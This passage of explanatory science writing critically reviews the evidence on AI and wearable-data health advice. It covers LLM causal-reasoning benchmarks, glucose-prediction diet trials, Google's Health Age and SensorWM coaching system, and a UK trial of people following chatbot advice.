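Standard tests rarely check whether a model can handle causal questions. Mirhosseini and Sefidgar (2026), in *How Well Do Benchmarks Evaluate LLMs' Use for Personal Health Informatics?*, reviewed eight sets of test questions. Of the 27,801 examples they could classify, 86.6% were requests for a recorded value, an average or total, or a trend. They classified questions such as how stress affects workouts as correlation analysis.

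Calculation is a separate problem, and software can help with it. *AskWearables* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) gave nine models 100 questions about simulated wearable records. Accuracy was 14 percentage points higher when tested code did the calculations than when the models read the raw log. But the code relates two measurements by computing their correlation, which can be calculated correctly and still be confounded.

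The most direct evidence on personal logs comes from tests of small models. In *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked three LLMs what might have caused college students to move less, sleep less or feel worse than usual on certain days. Asking for a cause invites speculation, but users do this too. Another LLM then checked 14,922 explanations against the records, using 16 yes-or-no questions. Unsupported causes, such as stress or fatigue, were the most common fault. Without special instructions to the models, the checks on causal claims found a problem 30 to 39% of the time, depending on the dataset. Telling the models to stay within the evidence reduced the overall fault score by about 40%. Giving them more data did not reliably help, and it made almost no difference in the dataset that included students' classes and deadlines.

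Stronger models do better on invented data, but most still draw conclusions the data can't support. In *CausalDS*, Leban, Saarinen and Sun (2026) gave 12 models a short story about how some variables affect one another, a table of data and a question. Some questions couldn't be answered from the data, and the right response was to decline. Every model correctly identified the causal structure in the story. The most common reasoning error was to claim that the data could establish an effect when they couldn't, and models that answered nearly every answerable question correctly declined only about half of the unanswerable ones. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, passed 96% of the pass-or-fail tasks in the more realistic of two exams, while the others passed between 59% and 81%. A sleep log doesn't come with a story that lists the hidden causes, so a chatbot reading one has less information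 to work with.

An LLM could instead help users design an experiment. *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested that skill in simulated systems. Several models scored above 95% on simple causal questions when they could run experiments and the question specified what to compare. In a harder task, models could run 15 experiments, choosing from about 25 controls, to find out why a system was failing. GPT-6 Astra found both a working repair and an adequate causal explanation in 43% of cases, and no other model exceeded 32%. Each experiment returned data on 400 units, whereas a person testing earplugs gets one night of data at a time.

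## Personalized diets from predicted blood sugar

One user's log is usually too short to show which habits help her. Another approach is to train a model on a week of data from each of several hundred people and use it to advise new users. Researchers have done this with food and blood sugar and have tested the resulting diets in randomized trials.

Blood sugar, or glucose, rises after a meal and usually falls back within a few hours. A continuous glucose monitor measures it every few minutes with a small sensor under the skin. People without diabetes now buy these monitors too. ConscienHealth's *Continuous Glucose Monitoring* (2024) put the market for personalized nutrition advice at more than $6 billion.

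### Predicting the response to a meal

In *Personalized Nutrition by Prediction of Glycemic Responses* (2015), Zeevi, Korem and colleagues at the Weizmann Institute in Israel followed 800 adults not diagnosed with diabetes for a week each. The participants wore glucose monitors whose readings they couldn't see, and they logged their food, sleep and exercise on a phone. They filled in questionnaires and gave blood, along with a stool sample that showed which bacteria lived in their gut. The data covered 46,898 ordinary meals and 5,107 standardized breakfasts, each containing 50 grams of carbohydrate.

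They measured the response to a meal as the area between the glucose curve and its starting level over the next two hours. The average response to bread was 44 mg/dL·h, equivalent to glucose staying 22 mg/dL above its starting level for the full two hours. The tenth of people with the smallest responses averaged below 15, and the tenth with the largest averaged above 79. Some people responded more to one test food than to another while others did the opposite, so no single ranking of foods is right for everyone.

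The researchers then trained a model to predict the response from 137 inputs, including the meal's nutrients, the time since the person last slept, blood test results and the abundance of various gut bacteria. They used gradient boosting, which builds thousands of small decision trees one after another. The first tree might make a rough estimate based on whether the meal contains more than 10 grams of carbohydrate and whether the person is overweight. The second is trained to predict the first tree's error, the third to predict the error that still remains, and so on. The final prediction is the sum of all the trees' outputs.

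The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.68 with the measured responses of people whose data it had not used in training, and 0.70 in a separate group of 100 people. Carbohydrate content alone had a correlation of 0.38. Squaring these correlations shows that the model explained about 46% of the variation in the main group, and carbohydrate content about 14%. *Continuous Glucose Monitoring for Metabolic Phenotyping and Precision Nutrition* (2026) reports that the model also predicted responses in an independent group that Mendes-Soares and colleagues studied later.

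A correlation across many people can overstate how well a model ranks foods for any one of them. Suppose one person's blood sugar responses average 20 and another's average 80. A model that always predicted 20 for the first and 80 for the second would correlate well with the combined data, but it couldn't help either of them choose between rice and bread. The Weizmann model does better than that because it also uses the contents of the meal, but its correlation of 0.68 doesn't show how much better.

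### From predictions to a menu

A small trial in the same paper tested whether the model could choose meals. For each of 26 new participants, a dietitian drew up four to six versions of every daily meal, equal in calories and suited to the person's tastes. Participants ate these meals during a first week of monitoring. For 12 people, the model ranked the options without using the person's measured response to the meal it was ranking. The meals with the lowest predicted responses became a one-week "good" diet, and those with the highest became a "bad" one. For the other 14, two experts chose the meals using the measured responses. Everyone followed both diets, in random order and without knowing which was which.

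Ten of the 12 people in the model's group had significantly larger responses in the bad week, as did eight of the 14 in the experts' group. Pizza, hummus and potatoes each appeared in the good diet of some participants and the bad diet of others.

The evidence for this advice is stronger than for the message about late coffee because the order of the two weeks was random. But the trial compared each person's best meals with their worst, not with their usual diet. It also had no group that followed a simple rule, such as picking the option with the least carbohydrate, so the result doesn't show how much the blood tests and gut bacteria data contributed.

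### Three trials against standard diets

Three later trials compared personalized diets with advice that people might otherwise get. Ben-Yacov, Godneva and colleagues (2021), in *Personalized Postprandial Glucose Response–Targeting Diet Versus Mediterranean Diet for Glycemic Control*, used the Weizmann model to choose meals for people with prediabetes, whose glucose is high but below the threshold for diabetes. Popp, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of a Personalized Diet to Reduce Postprandial Glycemic Response*, used the same model to score meals green, yellow or red in a New York weight-loss trial. *Effects of a personalized nutrition program on cardiometabolic health* (Bermingham, Linenberg and colleagues, 2024) tested ZOE's commercial programme, which also uses blood fats, gut bacteria and health history.

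HbA1c, one of the outcomes, is the percentage of hemoglobin (the protein that carries oxygen in the blood) that has glucose attached. It reflects average blood glucose over the previous two or three months, and a value of 6.5% or more indicates diabetes.

| | Ben-Yacov and colleagues | Popp and colleagues | Bermingham and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 225 with prediabetes | 204 overweight or obese, with prediabetes or type 2 diabetes | 347 aged 41–70, 86% women |
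| Length | 6 months, plus 6 of follow-up | 6 months | 18 weeks |
| Comparison | Mediterranean diet | Low-fat diet | US dietary guidelines |
| Contact with staff | Equal | Equal | More for the personalized group |
| Better on the personalized diet | Hours with high glucose, HbA1c, triglycerides, HDL cholesterol | Neither weight nor body fat | Triglycerides, weight, waist, HbA1c, diet quality |
| No clear difference | Glucose tolerance test, fasting glucose, weight, LDL cholesterol, blood pressure | Weight, body fat | LDL cholesterol, glucose, insulin, blood pressure |

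### Better glucose, but also far less carbohydrate

The prediabetes trial gave both groups the same support. Each participant met a dietitian every month, logged meals in an app and wore a monitor with hidden readings. Participants didn't know which diet they were on, though the dietitians did. The menus were designed to keep calories steady so that weight loss would not explain the result.

After six months, people on the personalized diet had cut their time with glucose above 140 mg/dL by 1.3 hours a day, compared with 0.3 hours for people on the Mediterranean diet. HbA1c fell by 0.16 percentage points on the personalized diet and 0.08 points on the Mediterranean diet, from a starting average of 5.9%. The groups did equally well on a glucose tolerance test, which measures the response to a standard sugary drink. Ben-Yacov and colleagues suggest that a single test taken at home may have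 been too unreliable to show a difference.

Adherence was high on both diets, with average adherence scores from the food logs staying above 80 out of 100 in each group. In questionnaires, 81% of the personalized group and 62% of the Mediterranean group rated their adherence as high. Participants didn't know whether their diet was personalized, so believing it was made for them can't easily explain the gap. The personalized group may have found eggs, nuts, cheese and meat easier to stick to.

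The differences in glucose and HbA1c were still there at 12 months, but only 83 people from the personalized group returned for that visit, compared with 94 from the Mediterranean group. The Mediterranean group had an extra reason to return, because the researchers had promised them their own blood sugar predictions at the end.

The cause of the improvement is less clear. The personalized group got 20% of its calories from carbohydrate, compared with 42% in the Mediterranean group. Carbohydrate is the main source of glucose in a meal, so a standard low-carbohydrate diet, which doesn't require a model or a stool sample, might have worked as well.

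Ben-Yacov and colleagues accept that lower carbohydrate intake could explain the benefit but think this unlikely. They point out that changes in carbohydrate intake had a correlation of only 0.27 with changes in HbA1c. However, the trial's averages and standard deviations imply an even weaker correlation, about 0.18, between the assigned diet and the change in HbA1c, so carbohydrate could account for the diet's whole effect. They also cite research in which low-carbohydrate diets did no better than others over a year or more, but their own main results come from six months. Finally, they note that the model often gave different scores to meals with the same amount of carbohydrate. This shows that the advice was personal, but only a comparison with an ordinary low-carbohydrate diet could show that personalizing it helped.

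The personalized nutrition company DayTwo and its investor Janssen paid for the trial, and the two senior researchers were paid consultants to DayTwo. The paper states that the companies had no role in designing, conducting or analyzing the trial.

### No extra weight loss

Both groups in the New York trial were asked to cut 500 calories a day and were offered the same 14 online counselling sessions. After six months, the low-fat group had lost 4.3% of its weight and the personalized group 3.3%. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 2.5 percentage points in favour of the low-fat diet to 0.4 points in favour of the personalized one. The personalized diet, as delivered in this trial, is therefore unlikely to produce much more weight loss than the low-fat diet.

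This could mean that lower glucose responses don't help people lose weight, or that participants received too little of the advice. Popp and colleagues had to send stool samples to Israel for analysis, so participants didn't learn which group they were in until week 5, when the scores were ready. The scores worked best if people entered a meal before eating it, but the personalized group logged any food on only 54% of days. That was more than the 41% in the low-fat group, so the scores may have encouraged people to use the app without changing their meals. The researchers found no difference between the groups in how their diets changed, though they had only one day's food record per visit, and only from some participants. About a quarter of those enrolled did not complete the six-month assessment.

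Popp and colleagues suggest that weight loss may need its own algorithm, with inputs such as appetite hormones and the energy a person burns. The suggestion is reasonable, but by making it they also concede that an algorithm can predict glucose well without predicting weight.

### The ZOE trial compared more than food scores

ZOE's participants ate test muffins while wearing a monitor, pricked a finger for a blood fat test and posted a stool sample. For the first four weeks, they took general app lessons on topics such as fibre and plant foods. In week 6 they received personal scores from 0 to 100 for individual foods and had a call with a staff member. They then took another 12 weeks of lessons while trying to reach a daily target score. The comparison group got a digital leaflet, a short video, online resources and a weekly email from a coach.

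The personalized group lost 2.2 kg on average, while the comparison group gained 0.3 kg. Triglycerides, a type of blood fat, fell by 0.13 mmol/L more in the personalized group, about a tenth of the average starting level. LDL cholesterol, the trial's other main outcome, did not differ between the groups.

Bermingham and colleagues, several of whom work for ZOE, say they deliberately didn't match the two groups for contact or intensity because they wanted to test the whole programme. The trial therefore supports the claim that people do better with ZOE than with a leaflet, but it can't show that this is because the scores are personal. Lessons, a daily target and regular food logging could all help someone eat less, and weight loss can itself lower triglycerides. ZOE's algorithm also learned its scores from experts' opinions about which foods suit different kinds of people, so the scores contain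 a good deal of general nutrition advice.

A fairer test would give all participants the same app and lessons, but half would see scores calculated for someone else. Bermingham and colleagues also call for research that separates the effect of the scores from the effect of the programme.

They also report that LDL cholesterol fell among the participants who followed the programme most closely and rose slightly among those who followed it least. This is weak evidence that the scores lower cholesterol, because people in the drug trials who took their placebo regularly also did better than those who didn't.

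In both trials with equal contact, the personalized diet produced no clear advantage in weight. Food4Me, a European trial that personalized advice using diet, body measurements and genes, also found no difference in weight at six months, although its participants ate better. The trials differ in too many ways to prove that extra contact explains ZOE's result, but it is the simplest explanation. (Researchers have tested nutrition chatbots separately.)

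### What a glucose reading stands in for

These trials all relied on surrogate outcomes, measurements that stand in for the outcome people care about. None counted cases of diabetes or heart disease, which would have taken many more people and years of follow-up. Because glucose responds to food within hours, *Effects of personalized diets by prediction of glycemic responses on glycemic control* (Rein, Ben-Yacov and colleagues, 2022) could compare the personalized and Mediterranean diets in just 23 people with newly diagnosed type 2 diabetes, each of whom tried both.

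A surrogate is reliable only if a treatment that improves it also improves the real outcome; an association between the two isn't enough. For example, hormone therapy improved women's cholesterol but did not protect them from heart disease.

The original case for targeting glucose after meals rests largely on associations. In the Weizmann data, people whose glucose rose more after meals tended to be older and heavier and to have higher HbA1c. Large rises may damage health, but early diabetes could also cause both the rises and later illness.

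Choosing food only for its effect on glucose can also favor unhealthy options. The model predicts a smaller glucose response when a meal contains more alcohol or more fat relative to carbohydrate. Beer and ice cream raised participants' glucose less, on average, than rice or potatoes did. In the trials, dietitians helped design the menus and guarded against such choices, but a person who chooses food by watching her own glucose monitor doesn't have that safeguard.

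Even the dietitians' menus involved a trade-off. In the prediabetes trial, the personalized group got 15.7% of its calories from saturated fat, compared with 9.3% in the Mediterranean group, and ate about 40% less fibre per calorie. Dietitians usually advise less saturated fat and more fibre. But triglycerides and HDL cholesterol improved more on the personalized diet. LDL cholesterol fell slightly less, though that difference could be due to chance. These results don't show which diet would lead to fewer heart attacks.

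HbA1c is a better surrogate than the response to one meal, because it reflects blood sugar over months and is used to diagnose diabetes. Ben-Yacov and colleagues compare their result with the Diabetes Prevention Program, a large American trial in which diet and exercise reduced the number of people who developed diabetes. HbA1c fell by about 0.1 points in that trial's first six months, so a small drop can accompany a lower risk of diabetes. But its participants also lost 5.6 kg and were more active, so the same drop might not protect people as much if it comes from eating less bread.

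One theory holds that repeated rises in blood glucose trigger hormonal changes that make people store fat. A later analysis of the New York trial, *Weight loss is associated with improved daytime time in range* (2025), found that people who lost more weight also tended to spend more time in a healthy glucose range. That could be because steadier glucose helps people lose weight, as the theory predicts, because losing weight improves glucose, or because eating less does both. The trial's randomized comparison is a better test, and it found that the personalized diet had no benefit for weight.

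*Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* (2026), a review of obesity treatment, describes glucose-guided advice as one tool among several, most useful for people who have diabetes or are at high risk of it. In the trials, too, the clearest benefit was better glucose levels in people whose glucose was already too high.

### When two monitors disagree

Advice based on glucose also depends on whether a monitor can distinguish a person's better meals from worse ones. Howard, Guo and Hall (2020), in *Imprecision nutrition?*, compared two brands of monitor worn at the same time by adults without diabetes. The two brands often ranked the same person's meals differently. Massachusetts General Hospital describes the rankings for the study's 16 participants as about 50% discordant between brands. Howard and colleagues concluded that using monitors to personalize meals "may be premature".

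Scientists at ZOE and their collaborators replied with a larger study, *Validity of continuous glucose monitoring for categorizing glycemic responses to diet* (Merino, Linenberg and colleagues, 2022), in which 394 people wore two monitors for up to two weeks. The researchers used Kendall's tau to compare how the two monitors ranked meals. Tau is the share of meal pairs that both monitors put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It was 0.87 for two monitors of the same brand, which disagreed on about one pair in 15, and 0.68 for two different brands, which disagreed on about one pair in six. ZOE tells customers that this research shows monitors can rank foods.

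The reply is convincing for two monitors of the same brand, but Howard and colleagues had asked about different brands, and only 34 of the 394 people wore one of each. For all meals combined, the correlation between readings was 0.56 for monitors of different brands and 0.97 for monitors of the same brand.

Merino and colleagues also report that a person's glucose response to the same meal typically varied by about 30% from day to day, far more than the difference between two monitors worn at once. Suppose one breakfast raises a woman's glucose by 40 units on average and another by 50. With 30% daily variation, trying each breakfast once would put them in the wrong order about 30% of the time. Trying each five times would reduce that to about 12%, but it would take ten mornings.

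Hall's group then gave 30 people without diabetes the same meals about a week apart, under close supervision while they lived at a research centre. The researchers collected 1,056 pairs of responses and judged individual responses unreliable (Hengist, Ong and colleagues, 2023, also titled *Imprecision nutrition?*). Personalized advice assumes that a person's responses to the same meal on different days vary much less than their responses to different meals. In the published version of the paper, quoted by ConscienHealth, the researchers say this assumption "has not been rigorously tested".

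Zeevi and colleagues had reported that responses to repeated test meals were reproducible, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.77. The two findings can both be true because those correlations compare people with one another. They show that someone with a large response to bread will probably have a large one next time, but not that she will respond more to bread than to rice both times.

The best defence of the Weizmann approach is that a model doesn't depend on one reading per meal. In a small trial by Zeevi and colleagues, participants' own first-week readings had a correlation of 0.70 with their readings after the same meals in the diet weeks, while the model's predictions had a correlation of 0.80. The model had learned from thousands of other meals, so chance variation in any one of them mattered less. A single high reading is much weaker evidence for giving up a food.

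## Google's health age and simulated futures

In November 2026, Google Research described a system that simulates a person's next 12 weeks under different habits and recommends the most promising ones (Lee, Esmaeilpour and colleagues, 2026). The Weizmann model, by comparison, predicted blood sugar for the two hours after a meal. In Google's system, Coachable Health Age converts wristband readings into an age in years, and SensorWM, short for Sensor World Model, forecasts signals such as resting heart rate from a person's steps, sleep and exercise. An LLM then writes a 12-week plan based on the highest-ranked simulated futures. The researchers tested the system on existing records rather than on users of the coach Google sells.

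### How the formula turns habits into years

A wristband can't measure ageing directly, so the formula borrows from published studies of disease. For each habit or reading it takes a hazard ratio for people like the user, relative to a reference group. The ratio for steps comes from a study of diabetes, for example, and the one for sleep from a study of heart attacks. The formula then combines them:

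age difference = (1/0.1) × the sum of (weight × log hazard ratio)

The formula uses logarithms so that it can add risks instead of multiplying them. Dividing by 0.1 converts risk into years, assuming the risk of death rises by about 10% with each year of age. Health Age is the user's actual age plus this difference in years.

The weights account for overlap between habits. People who walk a lot also tend to log many minutes of exercise, so counting both in full would count some of the same risk twice. Lee and colleagues calculated the weights from the correlations among the four main inputs in a group of Fitbit users. With only two inputs and a correlation of 0.5, each would get a weight of 0.67. The weights reduce double counting but don't correct for confounding, because the calculation doesn't use any health outcome. If walking and exercise are both partly signs of good health, the formula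 still gives people reduced credit for that part.

The paper's worked example is a 29-year-old who walks 9,000 steps a day, logs 420 active minutes a week, has a resting pulse of 60 and sleeps 7 hours a night:

| Input | Hazard ratio | Log | Weight | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 steps a day | 0.88 | −0.128 | 0.477 | −0.6 |
| 420 active minutes a week | 0.71 | −0.344 | 0.695 | −2.4 |
| Resting pulse of 60 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.707 | 0 |
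| 7 hours of sleep | 1.00 | 0 | 0.879 | 0 |
| Total | | | | −3.0 |

Her Health Age is therefore about 26. Fitbit counts each very active minute as two active minutes. Steps beyond 9,000 a day and active minutes beyond 500 a week don't lower Health Age any further, so these four inputs can put it at most 3.3 years below a person's actual age.

### The promise attached to 4,000 more steps

Suppose the same woman walked only 5,000 steps a day. The formula's reference is 8,000 steps, and each 1,000 steps below it raises her estimated risk. The formula would add 1.8 years for steps instead of subtracting a small amount, making her Health Age 28.4. If she increased her steps to 9,000 with no other changes, her Health Age would fall to 26.0, so the display would show an improvement of about 2.4 years.

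If only half of the association between steps and disease is causal, and the other half exists because healthier people walk more, her true gain is about 1.2 years. If none of it is causal, she gains nothing. The display shows 2.4 years in every case because the formula treats the whole association as causal.

Following the advice won't reveal the error either. Once her wristband records 9,000 steps a day, her Health Age will drop by the predicted 2.4 years, whether or not her risk of disease has fallen.

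The number also depends heavily on the weights. Without them, the same 4,000 steps would be worth 5.1 years. The weighted version is more sensible, but neither comes from an experiment in which people changed how much they walked.

### The penalty for sleeping past nine hours

The formula adds about 2.6 years for every hour of sleep beyond nine (10 × 0.879 × the log of 1.34). If an undiagnosed illness makes a man sleep ten hours a night instead of eight, his Health Age rises by that much. The increase could be a useful warning, since it might send him to a doctor, but it is useless as advice because the illness causes the long sleep (reverse causation). He can remove the whole penalty by setting his alarm an hour earlier, and he will still be ill.

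The 34% behind the penalty comes from *Sleep Duration and Myocardial Infarction* (Daghlas, Dashti and colleagues, 2019), which notes that observational studies leave sleep's causal role in heart attacks unclear. According to a summary by SOLACI, a Latin American society of heart specialists, people who slept more than nine hours had a 34% higher risk of a heart attack than those who slept six to nine. Google's formula applies this difference between groups to each extra hour of sleep, so before weighting it gives someone who sleeps 11 hours an 80% higher risk.

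Genetic studies can help show whether sleep length affects health or the reverse. In Mendelian randomization, researchers compare people who inherited gene variants associated with longer or shorter sleep. Illness can't change the genes someone was born with, so reverse causation is much less of a problem. *Association between sleep duration and metabolic syndrome*, which used this method, concluded that long sleep is unlikely to cause problems such as high blood pressure and high blood sugar. It had only eight variants for long sleep, compared with 27 for short sleep, so it could more easily have missed an effect of long sleep.

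The evidence that short sleep is harmful is stronger. *Associations between sleep duration and cardiovascular diseases*, which pooled genetic studies, found that people with a genetic tendency to sleep too little had 20% higher odds of a heart attack. The formula's penalty for sleeping less than six hours, about 1.6 years per hour, therefore has some causal support. But users see both penalties in the same unit, so they can't tell which has stronger evidence behind it.

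### How SensorWM simulates 12 weeks

SensorWM learned from 2.28 million person-weeks of data from 96,957 Fitbit users who had agreed to research use. All of it is observational.

The model works with weekly averages, which it divides into actions and states. There are three actions: steps, hours of sleep and minutes of cardio exercise. The states include resting heart rate, heart rate variability, breathing rate and time in each stage of sleep, along with age, sex and body mass index (BMI). A neural network converts the states into a list of 128 numbers. The forecast for the following week is

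next state = current state + F × (current state − previous state)

where F is a 128-by-128 table of multipliers that a second network produces from the current state and the week's actions. The model takes the latest change in the person's body, adjusts it in light of what the person is doing, and adds it on. It then treats its own forecast as the new current state and repeats the process up to week 12. To simulate a different future, the researchers keep the same starting point but replace the person's steps, sleep and exercise with those of a candidate plan.

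Oddly, this design makes the forecast effect of a change in habits depend on how a person's measurements were already changing. This is easier to see in a version with one number instead of 128. Suppose two women both have a resting pulse of 65, and the multiplier is 0.5 at their usual step count and 0.9 if they walk more. The first woman's pulse was 66 the week before, so the model forecasts 64.5 if she carries on as usual and 64.1 if she walks more. The second woman's pulse was 64 the week before, so her forecasts are 65.5 and 65.9, and walking more appears to raise her pulse. A third woman, whose pulse was 65 in both weeks, gets a forecast of 65 whether or not she walks more.

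The real model is more complicated, and nobody's readings are perfectly steady. But the equation still implies that reversing the latest change in a person's readings would reverse the simulated effect of a habit in the first week. Random variation between two weeks can therefore influence the predicted effect of a walk. That may be reasonable for extending a trend, but it is a strange way to represent what exercise does to the heart.

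### Why accurate forecasts don't establish effects

Lee and colleagues measured the accuracy of SensorWM's forecasts with R², the share of the variation in a measurement that the forecasts account for. R² averaged 0.664 across 20 measurements. For resting heart rate it was 0.877, compared with 0.705 for repeating the last recorded value. SensorWM beat all five comparison methods, including a general-purpose AI forecasting model, on 15 of the 20 measurements.

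The average across the 20 measurements slightly overstates the model's accuracy, because one of them is BMI, which barely changes in 12 weeks, and another is step count, which is also one of the model's inputs. As with the Weizmann model, some of the accuracy across many people may also come from knowing each person's usual level.

A bigger limitation for coaching is that the researchers gave the model each person's actual steps, sleep and exercise for the weeks it was forecasting. This is a fair test of whether the model can work out someone's pulse from what they did, but it doesn't show whether their pulse would have been different if they had done something else.

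An invented example shows how different those two questions can be. A woman has the flu for 2 weeks out of 12. In healthy weeks she walks 8,000 steps a day and her resting pulse is 62. In the flu weeks she walks 3,000 steps a day and her pulse is 70. A model given her step counts can forecast her pulse perfectly (an R² of 1). If it is used to simulate the flu weeks with 8,000 steps a day, it will predict a pulse of 62. But her pulse is high in those weeks because she has a fever, and walking another 5,000 steps a day would not bring it down.

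A low step count is useful for forecasting because it is a sign of illness, but that association can bias estimates of the effect of walking.

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the projections reflect "conditional observational associations rather than guaranteed causal treatment effects", and they list changes in diet, medication, illness and stress as possible confounders. The accuracy tests don't estimate causal effects at all, so the word "guaranteed" understates the limitation.

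### From a ranked future to a written plan

The system scores each candidate plan by dividing its benefit by one plus the effort it requires. The benefit is the projected Health Age after 12 weeks of unchanged habits minus the projected Health Age under the plan. To calculate effort, the system divides each change in behaviour by how much that behaviour normally varies for the user, squares the result and adds up the squares.

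Suppose a woman walks 5,000 steps a day, with a typical variation of 1,000, and only the direct credit for steps counts. Adding 1,000 steps has a benefit of 0.61 years and an effort of 1, for a score of 0.31. Adding 4,000 steps has a benefit of 2.4 years but an effort of 16, so its score is only 0.14. Whenever the benefit is proportional to the number of steps added, a change equal to the user's typical variation scores highest.

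Favouring small changes is sensible, because people are more likely to manage them. For one participant, the system chose a plan with a projected gain of 1.3 years over one with a projected gain of 6.7. But how much someone's behaviour has varied in the past is only a rough guide to how much they can change it. A nurse may walk more on some days because she is working on the ward, which doesn't mean she could walk as much on her days at a desk. Choosing the top-scoring plan also tends to select forecasts that are too optimistic by chance.

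Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash then receives up to three options, one based on sleep, one on movement and one on both. Each comes with a projected Health Age and resting pulse. Gemini writes a plan of 500 to 700 words, divided into three four-week phases.

The LLM's instructions call for the exact gain from each option but forbid the words "simulation" and "model". They tell it to call the two futures "Where Your Current Routine Leads" and "Your Personalized Pathways Forward". The aim is to avoid jargon, which is reasonable, but the instructions don't call for any mention of uncertainty. A user could read that a plan will take 2.4 years off her Health Age without learning that the number comes from a simulation based on other people's habits. The paper's caution about cause and effect is written for scientists, and the user doesn't see it.

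### A small gain in predicting disease

Lee and colleagues used data from All of Us, a large US research programme, to test whether Health Age predicts future illness. Of 14,663 Fitbit users with no diagnosis of high blood pressure, type 2 diabetes or cardiovascular disease at the start, 1,402 later received one.

They measured the improvement with the C-index, which takes pairs of people in which one is known to have been diagnosed first and gives the share in which the model assigned that person the higher risk. Random guessing would score 0.5. Age, sex and BMI alone scored 0.6485, and adding Health Age raised this to 0.6541, or about six more correct pairs in every 1,000. Among people under 50, it was about 11 more. The gain is small but unlikely to be due to chance. The test also isn't fully independent, because the formula's hazard ratio for steps came from an earlier study of the same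 programme.

The results give some support to using years as the unit. Each extra year of Health Age was associated with about a 2% higher risk of diagnosis, similar to the figure for a year of actual age. But the formula uses about 10% per year. At that rate, the 2.4-year improvement from going from 5,000 to 9,000 steps corresponds to about a 22% lower risk, compared with about 5% at 2% per year. A second analysis, which updated each person's Health Age every three months, found 4% per year, or about 9% for the same improvement. Both lower figures are associations, so they don't establish that improving Health Age reduces risk.

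Reverse causation could account for part of these associations, since early diabetes may make people walk less before they are diagnosed. In the second analysis, the researchers tried to limit this problem by using each three-month Health Age to predict diagnoses in the following three months. But diabetes can go undiagnosed for years, so looking only three months ahead removes only part of the problem.

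Health Age also changes considerably in ordinary life. Among 1,464 Fitbit users followed for two years, 549 improved by at least a year and 511 got worse by at least a year. A one-year drop after someone starts a plan is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that the plan caused it.

### Experts preferred the plans with simulations

Five lifestyle coaches and five doctors reviewed pairs of plans for 49 people. The same LLM had written both plans, one using the simulated futures and one using only the person's wearable history. The coaches preferred the plan that used simulated futures in 175 of 245 ratings (71.4%), and they expected people to stick to it better in 71.0%. They didn't know which plan was which.

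The coaches differed widely. Two chose the simulated plan in 98% and 90% of cases, and the other three chose it in 53% to 59%. The paper's 95% interval for the overall preference is 66% to 77%, which assumes that all 245 ratings are independent. An estimate of what coaches in general would prefer has only five data points, so its interval is much wider, roughly 46% to 97%.

It is also hard to attribute the coaches' preference to the simulations themselves. The largest difference was that coaches said 73.5% of the simulated plans contrasted the benefits of changing with staying the same, compared with 5.7% of the others. But the instructions for the simulated plans explicitly asked for that contrast and for a choice of options, while the instructions for the other plans asked for neither. The coaches may have just liked plans that offered a choice and a reason to change. Basing some plans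 on another person's projections would have shown whether the accuracy of the numbers mattered.

Doctors judged the exercise intensity safe in 99.2% of ratings of the simulated plans and 97.6% of ratings of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They rated the plans' claims about the body as correct about equally often, 97.1% of the time for the simulated plans and 97.6% for the others.

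Doctors had more doubts about the size of the projected gains. Some plans for inactive people with short sleep and a high BMI projected a Health Age four to five years lower after 12 weeks. One doctor wrote that such a drop from a little more sleep or walking was "unlikely to happen that quickly in a severely deconditioned patient". For this group, doctors found the simulated plans biologically plausible in 76% of ratings, compared with 82% for the ordinary plans. The researchers sorted the cases using the version of Health Age without the overlap weights, in which 1,000 steps count for 1.3 years instead of 0.6. If the plans also used that version, it could partly explain why the projected drops were so large.

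Coaches noticed a different fault in plans for people who were already very active but slept too little. Some plans recommended even more walking for people who already took 10,000 to 14,000 steps a day. The formula doesn't directly count steps above 9,000, so this advice was based on SensorWM's forecasts of pulse and active minutes. The coaches' preference for the simulated plans was weakest in this group, at 60%.

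The researchers also had an LLM compare 2,613 pairs of plans, and it chose the simulated ones 98.2% of the time. This result adds very little evidence because the main judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash, had also written the plans and was instructed to accept clearly worded projections as legitimate.

Researchers often evaluate these systems using ratings. Heydari and colleagues collected more than 7,000 from experts and ordinary users for Google's earlier health agent. Experts can catch dangerous exercise and implausible promises, and experienced coaches probably know something about what motivates people. But they can't tell from reading a plan whether walking 4,000 more steps will bring a benefit of 2.4 years or 1.2, since both numbers look reasonable. They may even prefer the plan that overstates the benefit, because it offers a stronger reason to change.

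### What a trial would have to measure

Nobody has yet followed these plans in a trial. Google has run a randomized trial of prompts to be more active, but it used a different system. Lee and colleagues call for randomized trials and say a natural next step is to follow users and see how the plans affect their habits and Health Age.

Telling people their health age might motivate them. The researchers cite trials in which telling people their "heart age" or "lung age" improved health behaviour, including quitting smoking, but they describe the results overall as inconsistent. A trial could test whether the simulated years add anything by randomly assigning people to the same plan with or without the simulated years, then comparing their steps and hours of sleep.

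Health Age would be a poor measure of whether the plans improve health. Steps and sleep are part of the formula, so people who walk more will usually get a lower Health Age even if their bodies don't change. A trial would need to measure outcomes outside the formula, such as blood pressure or HbA1c, and last long enough for them to change.

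## The UK trial of following a chatbot's personal advice

In July 2025, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies AI risks, had people discuss a personal problem with a chatbot and asked them two to three weeks later whether they had followed its advice. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports that about three quarters said they had. But their well-being was no better than that of people who had chatted with the same AI model about a hobby.

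### Eight versions of an adviser

The trial enrolled 2,302 UK adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant chose to discuss health, careers or relationships and answered 16 questions about that area. The health questions covered mostly the same topics as a wellness app, including poor sleep, too little exercise, weight and alcohol.

The researchers then randomly assigned each person to one of nine versions of a 20-minute conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Eight of the versions were about the person's problem, and they covered every combination of three settings:

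| Setting | Off | On |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | A brief instruction to keep the user safe | Detailed instructions to follow best practice, check whether advice might be unsuitable and refer to experts |
| Actionable advice | Any advice that could help, as from a good friend | Specific steps, as from a skilled counsellor or doctor |
| Personal information | The topic and one of the user's answers | Also demographic details and questionnaire results |

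With this design, the researchers could use all 2,046 people in the advice groups to test each setting, because it was on for about half of them and off for the rest. The remaining 256 people formed the control group and talked about a hobby or interest. About 95% of participants returned for the follow-up.

None of the chatbots had wearable data, so the trial tests how readily people follow a chatbot's advice but can't show whether advice based on such data is any good.

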